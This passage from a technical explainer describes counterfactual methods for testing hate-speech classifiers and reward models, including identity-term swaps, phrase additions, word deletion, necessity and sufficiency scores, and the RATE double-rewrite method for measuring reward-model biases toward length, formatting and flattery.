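Changing the instructions to Gemini has little effect on the error. In a smaller test by Toker and colleagues, a simpler prompt that keeps all other concepts fixed had a lower error (0.54) than their most detailed prompt (0.57), which they call the best. Both errors are far above that of the best matching method.

### Do the results carry over to real texts?

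Thirteen people reviewed samples of the generated texts. They found 94.2% of the intended properties in them, but only 84.7% in the job applications, where Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filtered out sensitive details. The reviewers rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility, but a classifier may still react to them differently than to human writing.

Toker and colleagues reply that their benchmark doesn't need to resemble the world. If a model's prediction changes between two generated texts, the size of that change is a fact about the model, and a good method should be able to estimate it. This is a fair defence of equations that treat race as a number from 0 to 3, but it doesn't justify applying the size of an effect to real job applications, where the ranking of the methods might also change. They also argue that more and more real text comes from language models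 anyway, which is a stronger argument for job applications than for insults on a forum.

The results for demographic properties need similar caution. Changing an applicant's gender moved GPT-4o's predictions about half as much as DeBERTa's (0.21 against 0.43, summed over the changes in all the probabilities). Toker and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to training that discourages bias. But DeBERTa, unlike GPT-4o, had learned from data in which the researchers deliberately linked gender to the applicant's rating. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the three fine-tuned models did.

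Adjustment is also easier on LIBERTy than on a forum because the researchers chose the personas and templates at random, so no hidden feature of the writer goes along with a particular gender or race. Every property they linked to another is in the equations. On a forum, the people who write anti-Semitic comments may differ from those who write anti-Asian ones in age, dialect and habits that nobody has recorded, so matching could have a larger error there than the 0.34 it had on generated texts.

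## What does replacing, adding or deleting a word show?

An edited comment has the same writer, topic and dialect as the original, so the two versions don't differ in the unrecorded habits that can spoil a matched comparison. The simplest edits replace, add or delete a word or short phrase, but each can change more about a text than the user intended.

### Replacing the name of a group

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. The sentences differ by only one word, so the difference in scores must come from that word.

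To measure such differences across a dataset, the researchers swapped identity terms for one another and averaged the absolute changes in score. If $\Phi(x)$ is the set of all versions of text $x$ with a different identity term, the gap for that text is

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" lowered the score to 0.02 with "straight", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". If these were the only alternatives, the gap for the original sentence would be the average absolute difference, (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. Absolute values keep increases and decreases in the score from cancelling out.

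On short harmless comments from another forum, the average gap was 0.14. Garg and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce it. One replaced every identity term with the same marker, which makes the gap zero by design. Another penalised the model during training for scoring a text and its swapped versions differently.

| Sentence | Original classifier | Identity terms hidden | Differences penalised |
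|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The researchers had left "Christian" out of the training terms, so the second classifier did not hide it. For the other three groups, this classifier passes an invariance test perfectly because it gives a harmless sentence the same score, 0.61, every time. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all three versions. An invariance test should therefore be used together with an output test.

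### When the swap changes the right answer

An invariance test assumes that both versions deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because people often use "gay" as an insult and rarely use "straight" that way. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. If a classifier scores the first sentence higher, the test shows that it reacted to the word, but that reaction may be correct.

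The researchers expected this problem to be more common in toxic comments. If a comment is hostile only because it uses a stereotype about one group, most swaps will make it harmless or nonsensical. They therefore measured toxic and harmless comments separately and concentrated on the harmless ones. The gap on toxic comments was 0.241, but nobody knows how much of it was justified. Some asymmetric pairs remain even among harmless comments, since replacing "black power" with "white power" can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one.

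Training a classifier to ignore identity can make it miss real abuse for the same reason. With the strongest penalty, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The new classifier caught only 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, and none of them had an asymmetric counterfactual.

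*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes an automatic filter for these pairs. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the sentence is with each group's name in it, and keeps only swaps between groups that could plausibly appear in the same place. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) applied this approach to posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites known for extremist content. The trained classifiers gave more similar scores to swapped sentences and detected hate speech about as well as before, or better. But a filter based on likelihood reflects what people usually write, so it may discard an unusual attack on a group, which is the kind a classifier might miss.

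In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) made label changes part of the test. They wrote short hateful statements containing emoji, then made small edits, many of them meant to make the statement harmless. One kind of edit replaces the protected group with something else, as in "I hate pizza". Another keeps the group but reverses the sentiment, for instance by changing a threat to support. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,930 statements. The researchers reviewed 289 that annotators disagreed on or found unrealistic, and replaced 119.

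Because every version has its own label, the test can require the score to change. Perspective's "identity attack" score gave these results, with a threshold of 0.5, for statements in which an emoji stood for the verb:

| Version | Correct label | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening emoji, protected group | Hateful | 94% |
| Threatening emoji, other target such as "bigots" | Not hateful | 6% |
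| Supportive emoji, protected group | Not hateful | 80% |

The third row shows that Perspective reacted mostly to the group and hardly to what the writer wanted to do to it. Without that row, the 94% in the first row would look like good performance, and the second row would seem to confirm it. An ordinary identity swap from one protected group to another might have found no fault.

Human editors can also produce label-changing pairs for existing texts, but each pair may test a different property. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) examined pairs whose editors had only been told to change the label with as few edits as possible. In one pair, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". In the hate-speech pairs, 55% of the edits involved emotional words, 23%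 identity terms and 16% negation, with some overlap. The average change in score over such a collection mixes the effects of all these properties.

### Names and sentences nobody would write

Replacing a person's name avoids some of these problems, because "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Taylor Swift" are equally hostile. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a toxicity model scored these two sentences 0.80 and 0.74. It scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69.

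For a larger test, the researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit, and replaced a pronoun such as "he" with the names of controversial public figures. They started from pronouns because comments that already contain a name may reflect the usual topics and tone of discussions about that person. The difference between a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores across all the names averaged 0.10 to 0.12. Individual names had smaller average effects, ranging from lowering the score by almost 0.02 to raising it by a little over 0.03.

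Even such small changes can affect decisions. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the comments a model labelled toxic before and after each replacement. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the number of comments labelled toxic in only one version divided by the number labelled toxic in at least one. The average was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. They read this as roughly 10% to 40% of toxic labels flipping, but the Jaccard distance is not the percentage of labels that flip. If a model labels 20 comments toxic before the replacement and 20 afterwards, with 15 in common, the distance is 10/25 = 0.40, although only 5 of the original 20 comments (25%) have lost the label.

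The researchers also note that names carry meaning, so "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. Less famous names can also suggest nationality, caste or religion. Replacing a first name to change a person's apparent ethnicity may also change their apparent age and social class, so the difference in score reflects all three. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing several names for each ethnicity and matching them on the age and class that readers associate with them. A single pair of names isn't enough. Timberlake's score is 0.10 above Perry's but 0.21 above Rihanna's, so the apparent effect of naming a man rather than a woman would roughly double if the tester picked Rihanna instead of Perry.

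Swaps can also produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. A search-and-replace command that turns "straight" into "gay" also turns "a straight answer" into "a gay answer". "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church", because the command changes the group but not the building. Replacing the Jewish bankers in a conspiracy theory with Asian ones applies a stereotype about Jews to Asian people. If the score falls, the classifier may be treating the groups differently, or it may not recognise the stereotype when it is applied to another group. Making the rest of the comment fit the new group would require rewriting the whole comment.

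Garg and colleagues limited their measurements to texts of at most ten words or word pieces, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. Many testers go further and write templates. In *Lost in Moderation*, the commercial services gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average toxicity score of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. They gave "Being Asian is fun" 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33. Like the template sentences about politics, these sentences may be a poor guide to real comments.

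The surrounding text can also affect the result of a swap. In the name experiment, replacements tended to have larger effects on comments with low toxicity scores (correlation −0.48). *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested classifiers whose training data included swapped texts. These classifiers treated groups more evenly than the original model did in harmless phrases, such as "hug" followed by a group's name, but less evenly in toxic phrases, such as "destroy" followed by the name.

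### Adding a phrase

A tester can add words to a comment without changing the rest. Participants in the Kaleidoscope study tried this with Detoxify, a classifier that the company Unitary had trained on Wikipedia comments, and with an offensive-language classifier from TweetNLP, a library of models for tweets. One participant had collected white supremacist "dog whistles", coded remarks that sympathisers understand. Suresh and colleagues report that adding "thanks for reading" to the end of each lowered Detoxify's removal probability by 21% and left TweetNLP's unchanged.

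Another participant had collected random, harmless comments. Adding "Yes, I'm gay" to them raised the removal probability by 26.2% with Detoxify and 52.4% with TweetNLP. These figures are presumably percentage points, since Kaleidoscope displays differences between probabilities.

It would be natural to conclude that Detoxify is lenient towards polite racists. But "thanks for reading" adds three words as well as politeness, and a model that gives lower scores to longer comments would also react to it. The study reports no control for length. A simple one is to add a neutral phrase of equal length, such as "posted on Tuesday", to the same comments. If $x_p$ is the comment with the polite phrase and $x_n$ the comment with the neutral one, the effect of the first splits into two parts:

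$$f(x_p) - f(x) = \bigl[f(x_n) - f(x)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x_p) - f(x_n)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding three words of any kind, and the second is the effect of adding polite words instead of neutral ones. Suppose the comments average 0.60 without an addition, 0.45 with the neutral phrase and 0.39 with the polite one. The total shift is −0.21, of which −0.15 comes from adding three words and −0.06 from politeness. If the neutral phrase left the average at 0.60, length couldn't explain any of the shift.

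Adding "Yes, I'm gay" to an unrelated comment introduces both the word "gay" and a personal statement that answers no question. Comparing the result with the same comment plus "Yes, I'm tall" would therefore isolate the effect of "gay" better than comparing it with the original comment. Adding "Yes, I'm straight" would show whether the classifier reacts to any mention of sexual orientation.

No phrase is neutral for every classifier. A model trained on spam might react to "posted on Tuesday", and words of equal length can break into different numbers of tokens. Testing ten phrases that seem neutral is safer than testing one, because it shows how much the results vary. If those phrases lower the score by 0.02 to 0.20, a polite phrase that lowers it by 0.21 isn't clearly different from them.

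### Testing length by padding and trimming

The same method can test whether a classifier reacts to length, which the comparison of anti-Semitic and anti-Asian comments could not settle. The tester adds neutral sentences to the short comments until they are as long as the long ones. The three invented models from earlier would then respond as follows:

| Invented model | Short anti-Semitic comment | After padding | Short anti-Asian comment | After padding |
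|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Content-only | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The length-only and content-only models produced the same concept-level shift of 0.24, but padding lowers the length-only model's score by 0.40 and doesn't affect the content-only model's score. For the mixed model, padding shows the effect of length and leaves the 0.10 difference between the groups unchanged. With a real classifier, adding the text in steps, say 5, 10, 20 and 40 words, is better because it can show whether the score falls gradually or drops at a certain length.

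Besides raising the word count, padding reduces the share of the comment that is abusive and may push the abuse towards the end, where some models fail to detect it. To check whether position matters, a tester can place the filler before the comment in one version and after it in another. Repeating the whole comment can help separate the effect of length from that of dilution, since it doubles the length without changing the proportion of hostile words. But it also doubles the number of insults and looks strange, so it can only supplement the other tests.

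In the reverse test, the tester trims long comments by removing sentences that people have judged harmless, so the abuse stays. If a classifier reacts to length alone, cutting a comment from 50 words to 10 should raise the score about as much as padding it from 10 to 50 lowers it. If both edits lower the score, length can't be the only cause, and the removed sentences may have contained something hostile. Keeping only the first ten words, as Liu and Shu did with Reddit comments, makes it more likely that hostile text is removed.

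Sometimes an addition is meant to change the label. Kirk and colleagues made neutral statements such as "My new manager is a woman" hateful by adding negative emoji. Perspective flagged 73% of the versions with an emoji and 65% of those without, so the emoji made little difference. A model the researchers had trained on emoji had learned to react to them. It flagged 99% of the versions with an emoji, but it still wrongly flagged 55% of the neutral statements.

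### Deleting a word

To find out which words in a comment raised its score, a tester can delete them one at a time. This is called leave-one-out scoring. The importance of word $i$ is the drop in score when it is missing:

$$I_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the comment without word $i$. For a comment of twenty words, the method requires 21 scores. It works well when one word is responsible, but it can fail completely when two words are.

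A hypothetical classifier gives 0.9 to any comment with at least one insult and 0.1 to all others. It gives 0.9 to the comment "You idiot, only a moron would post this". Deleting either "idiot" or "moron" leaves the score at 0.9 because the other insult remains. Judged by single deletions, both words therefore have zero importance, although they are the only reason for the high score. Deleting both lowers it to 0.1.

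Deleting words one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose another classifier gives a comment 0.9 if it contains both a hostile verb and the name of a protected group, and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting either "hate" or "women" from "I hate women" lowers the score by 0.8, so the two importances add up to 1.6, twice the effect of deleting both words.

A popular method called SHAP avoids this double counting. It is based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. In the first example, "idiot" raises the score by 0.8 if it is added before "moron" and by nothing if it is added after, an average of 0.4. In the second, "women" raises the score by nothing if it is added before "hate" and by 0.8 if it is added after, again an average of 0.4. The importances now add up correctly, but they no longer show that either insult was enough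 in the first comment and that both words were needed in the second.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, use two numbers instead of one. A word's necessity is the probability that replacing it would change the classifier's decision. Its sufficiency is the probability that putting it into a similar text without it would produce the decision. If $c$ is a text similar to the comment, 1 means hateful and 0 means not hateful, then for a word $w$ and an alternative $w'$,

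$$N_w = \Pr\bigl(f(c_{w \to w'}) = 0 \mid w \text{ in } c,\; f(c) = 1\bigr)$$

$$S_w = \Pr\bigl(f(c_{w' \to w}) = 1 \mid w' \text{ in } c,\; f(c) = 0\bigr)$$

In the comment with two insults, each insult has low necessity and high sufficiency. For a good hate-speech classifier, "women" in "I hate women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because most sentences about women are harmless.

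The researchers estimate both numbers by changing random groups of words. For necessity, they always include the word in question in the group and check how often the decision changes. For sufficiency, they keep the word, change others and check how often the decision stays the same. Because they also change several words at once, they can detect the combined effect of two insults, which leave-one-out scoring misses.

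They trained six versions of BERT on three datasets, with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general, and calculated the scores for "women" and "Muslims" in plainly hateful test sentences. They then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group. Four of the results, with datasets named after their first authors, were:

| Training data | Group | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
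|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | Women | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

The last two classifiers have almost the same SHAP score, but one flagged harmless sentences about Muslims more than three times as often as the other. Their sufficiency scores reflect this difference. For some other classifiers, sufficiency corresponds less closely to how often they flag harmless sentences. On sentences about women, one with a sufficiency of 0.71 flagged 36% of the harmless ones, while another with 0.64 flagged 42%.

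Low necessity scores also predicted that a classifier would wrongly flag hostile remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Founta classifier trained on abuse, which had the lowest necessity scores for both groups, flagged 37% of these remarks. A hate-speech classifier trained on a third dataset had necessity scores of 0.96 and 0.97 and flagged none.

Adding and deleting words can roughly separate sufficiency from necessity without special software. Adding "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments raised their scores, which is evidence about sufficiency. Leave-one-out scoring, which deletes one word at a time, mainly tests necessity. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) used both edits on a toxicity model, adding terms to texts and hiding them in toxic ones. The model didn't seem sensitive to Dixon and colleagues'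 list of identity terms. A method that combined word-importance scores across many texts found the terms with the largest effects in both directions.

### Broken text and how to repair it

Deleting "moron" from "You idiot, only a moron would post this" leaves an ungrammatical sentence. A classifier trained on complete comments has seen few like it, so its score may change because the text is broken rather than because "moron" is missing. Balkır and colleagues describe this as the main objection to methods that delete words. They also cite Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), who argue that such explanations can convey something other than what people expect. A user who sees that deleting a word lowered the score will assume the word's meaning was responsible.

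Replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol doesn't fully solve the problem, because BERT saw many masks during its original training but usually none while it was learning to detect hate speech. A simple check is to delete harmless words as well. If removing "a" changes the score as much as removing "moron", the test is probably measuring the model's reaction to broken grammar.

Balkır and colleagues instead fill the gap with plausible words from a language model, a version of GPT-2 that can insert between one and seven tokens. They trained it only on text that people had labelled harmless. Otherwise, the model might fill a gap before "women" with hateful words, and the classifier would flag the sentence because of those words, making "women" look sufficient when it wasn't. Users who see the filled sentences can also judge whether the test was reasonable.

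The result of replacing a word depends on which model fills the gap. Earlier methods used BERT, which guesses the missing word correctly about half the time. When it does, the edited sentence is the same as the original and the score can't change, so predictable words look unimportant. GPT-2 gave more varied results, such as "I hate surprises" for "I hate women", but the sentences became less fluent as the number of gaps grew. It also made unintended changes, such as putting "American people are the dumbest people" inside a sentence beginning "I don't believe that", which reverses the meaning. Filling the gap makes the text more natural but introduces new unintended changes.

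### Word edits in language models

Language models often give different answers to the same text, so one changed answer after an edit proves little. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace a word with one that has a similar embedding and collect many answers to each version of the text. They then compare the similarity between the two sets of answers with the similarity among the answers to the original. If the original answers have an average similarity of 0.90 among themselves, the word probably doesn't matter when their average similarity to the new answers is 0.89, but probably does when it is 0.70.

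In one of Rauba and colleagues' examples, a model giving legal advice was sensitive to a person's name, although the name should have been irrelevant. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it needs many answers. With 100 words, five replacements for each and 20 answers per version, including the original, a tester would have to collect 10,020 answers. Words with similar embeddings can also have opposite meanings. Replacing "legal" with "illegal" should change the advice, so a user can rely on the sensitivity score only to decide where to look.

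Most moderation tests require only a yes or no, which makes them simpler. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current language models 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed 32 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.8%, which was 8.3 percentage points more than its average miss rate for the other six groups in the same sentences. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

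The swap also ruled out some apparent bias. Across the full HateCheck suite, the models flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than about others. These differences largely disappeared when only the group's name changed between sentences. The differences came from reclaimed slurs, insulting words that members of a group use for themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

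Wang and Song also prompted the models for explanations of their decisions. In 22 of 30 templates, Hy4 described the statements it missed as personal dislike or an attack on one individual, but treated the same wording about other groups as an attack on the group. Such explanations don't necessarily show what caused a decision, and Wang and Song treat them only as stated criteria. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. It also made one model miss more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

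Hy4 missed both "I really can't stand women like you" and "Women are just so sickening". People often say "women like you" in a quarrel with one person, so identical wording may not mean quite the same thing for every group. That can't be the whole explanation, since the second sentence doesn't contain the phrase.

It is harder to decide whether a model's response should stay the same when the edit changes who is speaking. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) kept jokes constant and swapped the identities of the teller and the listener. Language models refused up to 67.5% more often when the teller belonged to a privileged group, and rated the jokes up to 1.5 points more harmful on a five-point scale. The paper treats this as unfairness. But many people would also judge a joke about a minority differently if the teller belonged to that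 minority, so equal treatment isn't obviously the right standard for every joke.

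## Can a language model change one property and leave the rest alone?

Swapping a word can change which group a comment mentions, but sarcasm, helpfulness and reading difficulty depend on the whole text. To make a hostile comment friendly, an editor has to choose different verbs, remove the sneering and perhaps add a greeting, and any of these changes may also affect the comment's length or meaning. Lemberger and Saillenfest point out in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* that it is often far from obvious what a text would look like if only one property changed.

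People can write such versions by hand, as crowdworkers did for the CEBaB restaurant reviews, but using a language model is much cheaper. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to have GPT-4o, released in 2024, rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each.

To change a text's sentiment, they gave GPT-4o a short instruction to adjust it to be positive or negative, "but change *nothing* else". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a longer instruction to have the model identify the parts of an answer that affect the chosen property, change only those, and then confirm that all other properties are the same.

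The wording of the instruction also determines what the test measures. Asking for a "more helpful" answer lets the rewriter decide what helpfulness means, while asking for one made more helpful by adding relevant information defines helpfulness partly as detail. Reber and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the rewrites and adjusting the instruction until the rewrites look right.

Even with a careful instruction, the rewriter changes more than the intended property. When GPT-4o shortened film reviews, it also removed stray formatting code. When a text was a question, the rewriter often answered it, so the researchers had to forbid this explicitly. They also warn that language models trained to be safe tend to avoid making an answer less helpful.

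### Correcting a rewrite with a second rewrite

Reber and colleagues developed their method, RATE, for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Developers usually train the reward model itself on pairs of answers from which people have picked the better one. If it favours long answers, the chatbot may learn to ramble. In the formula that developers commonly use, the difference between two scores determines the probability that answer $y_1$ is better than answer $y_0$:

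$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(y_1) - f(y_0))}}$$

A lead of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 57%, and a lead of 0.8 to 69%.

We can test whether a reward model favours positive texts by comparing the average scores of positive and negative ones, but other differences between the two sets can distort the result. Another method is to rewrite each text with the opposite sentiment and compare the scores of the two versions. In an invented example, a negative film review full of typos scores 2.0. The rewriter makes it positive, which adds 0.3, but also corrects the typos, which adds 0.5.

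| Version of the review | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 2.0 |
| Rewritten to be positive | Positive | No | 2.8 |
| Rewritten again to be negative | Negative | No | 2.5 |

Comparing the original with the positive version gives an effect of 0.8, most of which comes from the spelling. RATE therefore has the model rewrite the positive version to be negative again. The negative tone returns but the typos don't, so the score falls only to 2.5. The true effect of the tone is the difference between the two rewritten versions, 2.8 − 2.5 = 0.3. Like the neutral phrase in the test of "thanks for reading", the second rewrite gives the tester a comparison text that shares the unwanted change.

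To write this as a formula, let $r_1(x)$ be text $x$ rewritten to have the property and $r_0(x)$ the text rewritten to lack it. For a text that lacks the property, the two estimates are

$$\text{one rewrite: } f(r_1(x)) - f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{two rewrites: } f(r_1(x)) - f(r_0(r_1(x)))$$

For a text that already has the property, RATE reverses the order, and the estimate from two rewrites is $f(r_1(r_0(x))) - f(r_0(x))$. RATE averages these differences over all the texts. It also reports separate averages for texts that started with the property and texts that didn't, because these can differ. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful might lower the score more than making an unhelpful one helpful raises it.

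Two of the researchers' own examples show how much the second rewrite can matter. They come from explanations that Reddit users wrote, which GPT-4o made longer and then shorter again. ArmoRM, a published reward model, scored all three versions:

| Text | Original | Longer | Short again | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of the advantages of solid-state drives | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
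| Question about orcs in *World of Warcraft* | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o tidied the list's formatting and kept it tidy when it shortened the text. Three quarters of the apparent effect of length disappears once both versions are tidy. In the question, GPT-4o replaced "IRL" and "WoW" with full words and used the full words again in the short version. Here, a single rewrite makes the penalty for length look too small. Neither row alone is a reliable estimate, because the wording of every rewrite is partly random, so RATE relies on averages over thousands of texts.

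### When the errors do not cancel

RATE depends on two assumptions. The off-target changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. Reber and colleagues divide a text into the property under study, $w$; things that a rewrite leaves alone, $z$, such as the topic and the language; and things it may change, $u$, such as spelling and word choice. The score then has to have the form

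$$f(x) = g(w, z) + h(u)$$

Let $u'$ be the spelling and word choice after one rewrite and $u''$ after two. The difference between the rewritten versions is

$$\bigl[g(1,z) - g(0,z)\bigr] + \bigl[h(u') - h(u'')\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the true effect. The second averages zero if both rewrites draw their wording from the same distribution. A single rewrite instead compares $h(u')$ with $h(u)$ from the original text. People's spelling and word choice differ from GPT-4o's, so that difference need not average zero. The property can interact with the topic, because $g$ contains both, but not with the spelling.

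Suppose instead that the rewriter adds a few sentences when it makes a review positive but not when it makes one negative, and that the extra length adds 0.2 to the score. A positive review with typos starts at 2.3. The negative version scores 2.3 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the version rewritten back to positive scores 2.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.0. RATE estimates an effect of 0.5, although the true effect of tone is still 0.3.

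If a review starts out negative, its positive version, with the added sentences, scores 3.0. If the rewriter keeps those sentences when it makes the review negative again, the score falls to 2.7 and the estimate is 0.3, which is correct. If it cuts them, the score falls to 2.5 and the estimate is again 0.5. A tester can look for this problem by comparing the average length of the positive and negative rewrites. Equal lengths don't rule out other one-sided changes, such as more vivid adjectives in the positive versions.

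If the effects of different properties aren't additive, RATE's estimate can be correct for the rewritten texts but wrong for the originals. If a reward model raised its score for a positive tone only when the spelling was correct, changing only the tone of the misspelled review would have no effect. RATE would still report 0.3 because it compares two corrected versions. This would be a serious limitation for a classifier used on a forum where most comments contain slang and typos, since RATE would measure its reaction to cleaned-up text.

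The second rewrite also has to restore the original property, which is difficult if the text never clearly had it. One chatbot answer recommended bouillabaisse as a "great example" of a seafood soup, but the experiment labeled the answer negative. GPT-4o changed the phrase to "wonderful example", and the score rose only from 0.100 to 0.102. When told to make the text negative again, GPT-4o called the soup a "disappointing example", and the score fell to 0.051. The double rewrite therefore compares praise with criticism, although the original contained no criticism. In a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites turned "always the same size" into "annoyingly the same size". Testers can avoid such cases by choosing texts that clearly have or lack the property.

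### Tests with planted correlations

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on the misspelled film reviews that had made a reward model seem to penalise an opening vowel. One misspelled review scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowered its score by 2.0 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, so it correctly estimates that the vowel had no effect.

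In the most extreme sample from the experiment on length and sentiment, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. Statistical adjustment would have failed on this sample because it contained no long and short reviews with the same sentiment. RATE doesn't need the sample to contain such pairs, because the rewriter creates them. Its estimate of the effect of length stayed close to zero, as the researchers expected, however strongly length and sentiment were correlated.

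Another experiment measured how strongly ArmoRM rewards helpful answers, using 5,148 answers that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. In the first sample, helpful answers were as likely to be complex as simple. In the last, all the helpful answers were complex and all the unhelpful ones were simple. The plain estimate rose as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased, but both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the one from two rewrites varied less.

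This stability shows that the planted correlation didn't drive the results, but not that the estimates were the right size, because nobody knew the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM. If GPT-4o had added the same amount of extra detail to every answer it made more helpful, the estimate would have been too high in every sample and just as stable. GPT-4o also didn't see the question behind each answer, which makes it hard to judge what would help the person asking.

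### Do reward models prefer longer answers?

The plain comparison and RATE often gave quite different results on existing reward models. Researchers had suspected one of these models, FsfairX, of favouring long answers. RATE found a smaller effect of length than the plain comparison did, so some of the model's reputation may come from other differences between long and short answers. The company NCSOFT built another model, OffsetBias, to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including the one towards length. RATE indicated that NCSOFT had removed the remaining length effect, but OffsetBias gave lower scores to complex answers, which was probably not intended. ArmoRM showed little length effect and no penalty for complex answers.

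In these tests, "longer" means whatever GPT-4o produces when asked for a longer version. It might add 20 words to one answer and 200 to another, so the results don't give an effect per word. RATE treats every property as something a text either has or lacks, and Reber and colleagues leave differences in degree to future work.

It is also hard to lengthen an answer without adding content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite to test models for five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one example, a short answer about the benefits of exercise mentions heart health, muscles and stress. The longer version adds practical advice, to jog or cycle for 30 minutes a day, and a technical detail, the hormone cortisol. Rewriting it to be shorter would probably remove these additions, leaving them in only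 one of the two versions, which violates RATE's assumption about direction.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) tries to separate length from content with training pairs for reward models. Some pairs have similar content but different lengths, and others have similar lengths but different content. A preference for the longer answer when the content is similar suggests a reaction to length, while a preference between equally long answers can't come from length. How well this works depends on how similar the content really is.

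Length effects have also persisted despite years of work on them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as higher scores for the styles of particular language models. If a reward model scores the rewriter's style highly, a single rewrite can score higher than the human original, whatever property the tester asked to change. RATE compares two rewrites by the same language model, which share its style, so it should remove most of this advantage.

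### Comparing the models with people

A model's reaction to a property isn't always a mistake. Readers may also prefer a list to a dense paragraph, so Bharadwaj and colleagues showed three people 100 pairs of rewritten answers for each property and took the majority choice. The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same collection of preferences, and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) used as judges, which read two answers and pick the better one.

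The reward models preferred the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists was stronger but less worrying, because people also liked lists, and the models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Across all five properties, they disagreed in 39.4% of pairs.

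The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of the pairs. Comparing only the overall rates would miss this disagreement, so agreement on individual pairs matters too. The language-model judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These percentages show how often a model scores one version higher than the other, not by how much. If a rewrite raises 60 scores by 0.01 and lowers 40 by 1.00, the rewritten version scores higher 60% of the time. RATE's original estimate averages the differences, so it would show the rewrite lowering the score by 0.39.

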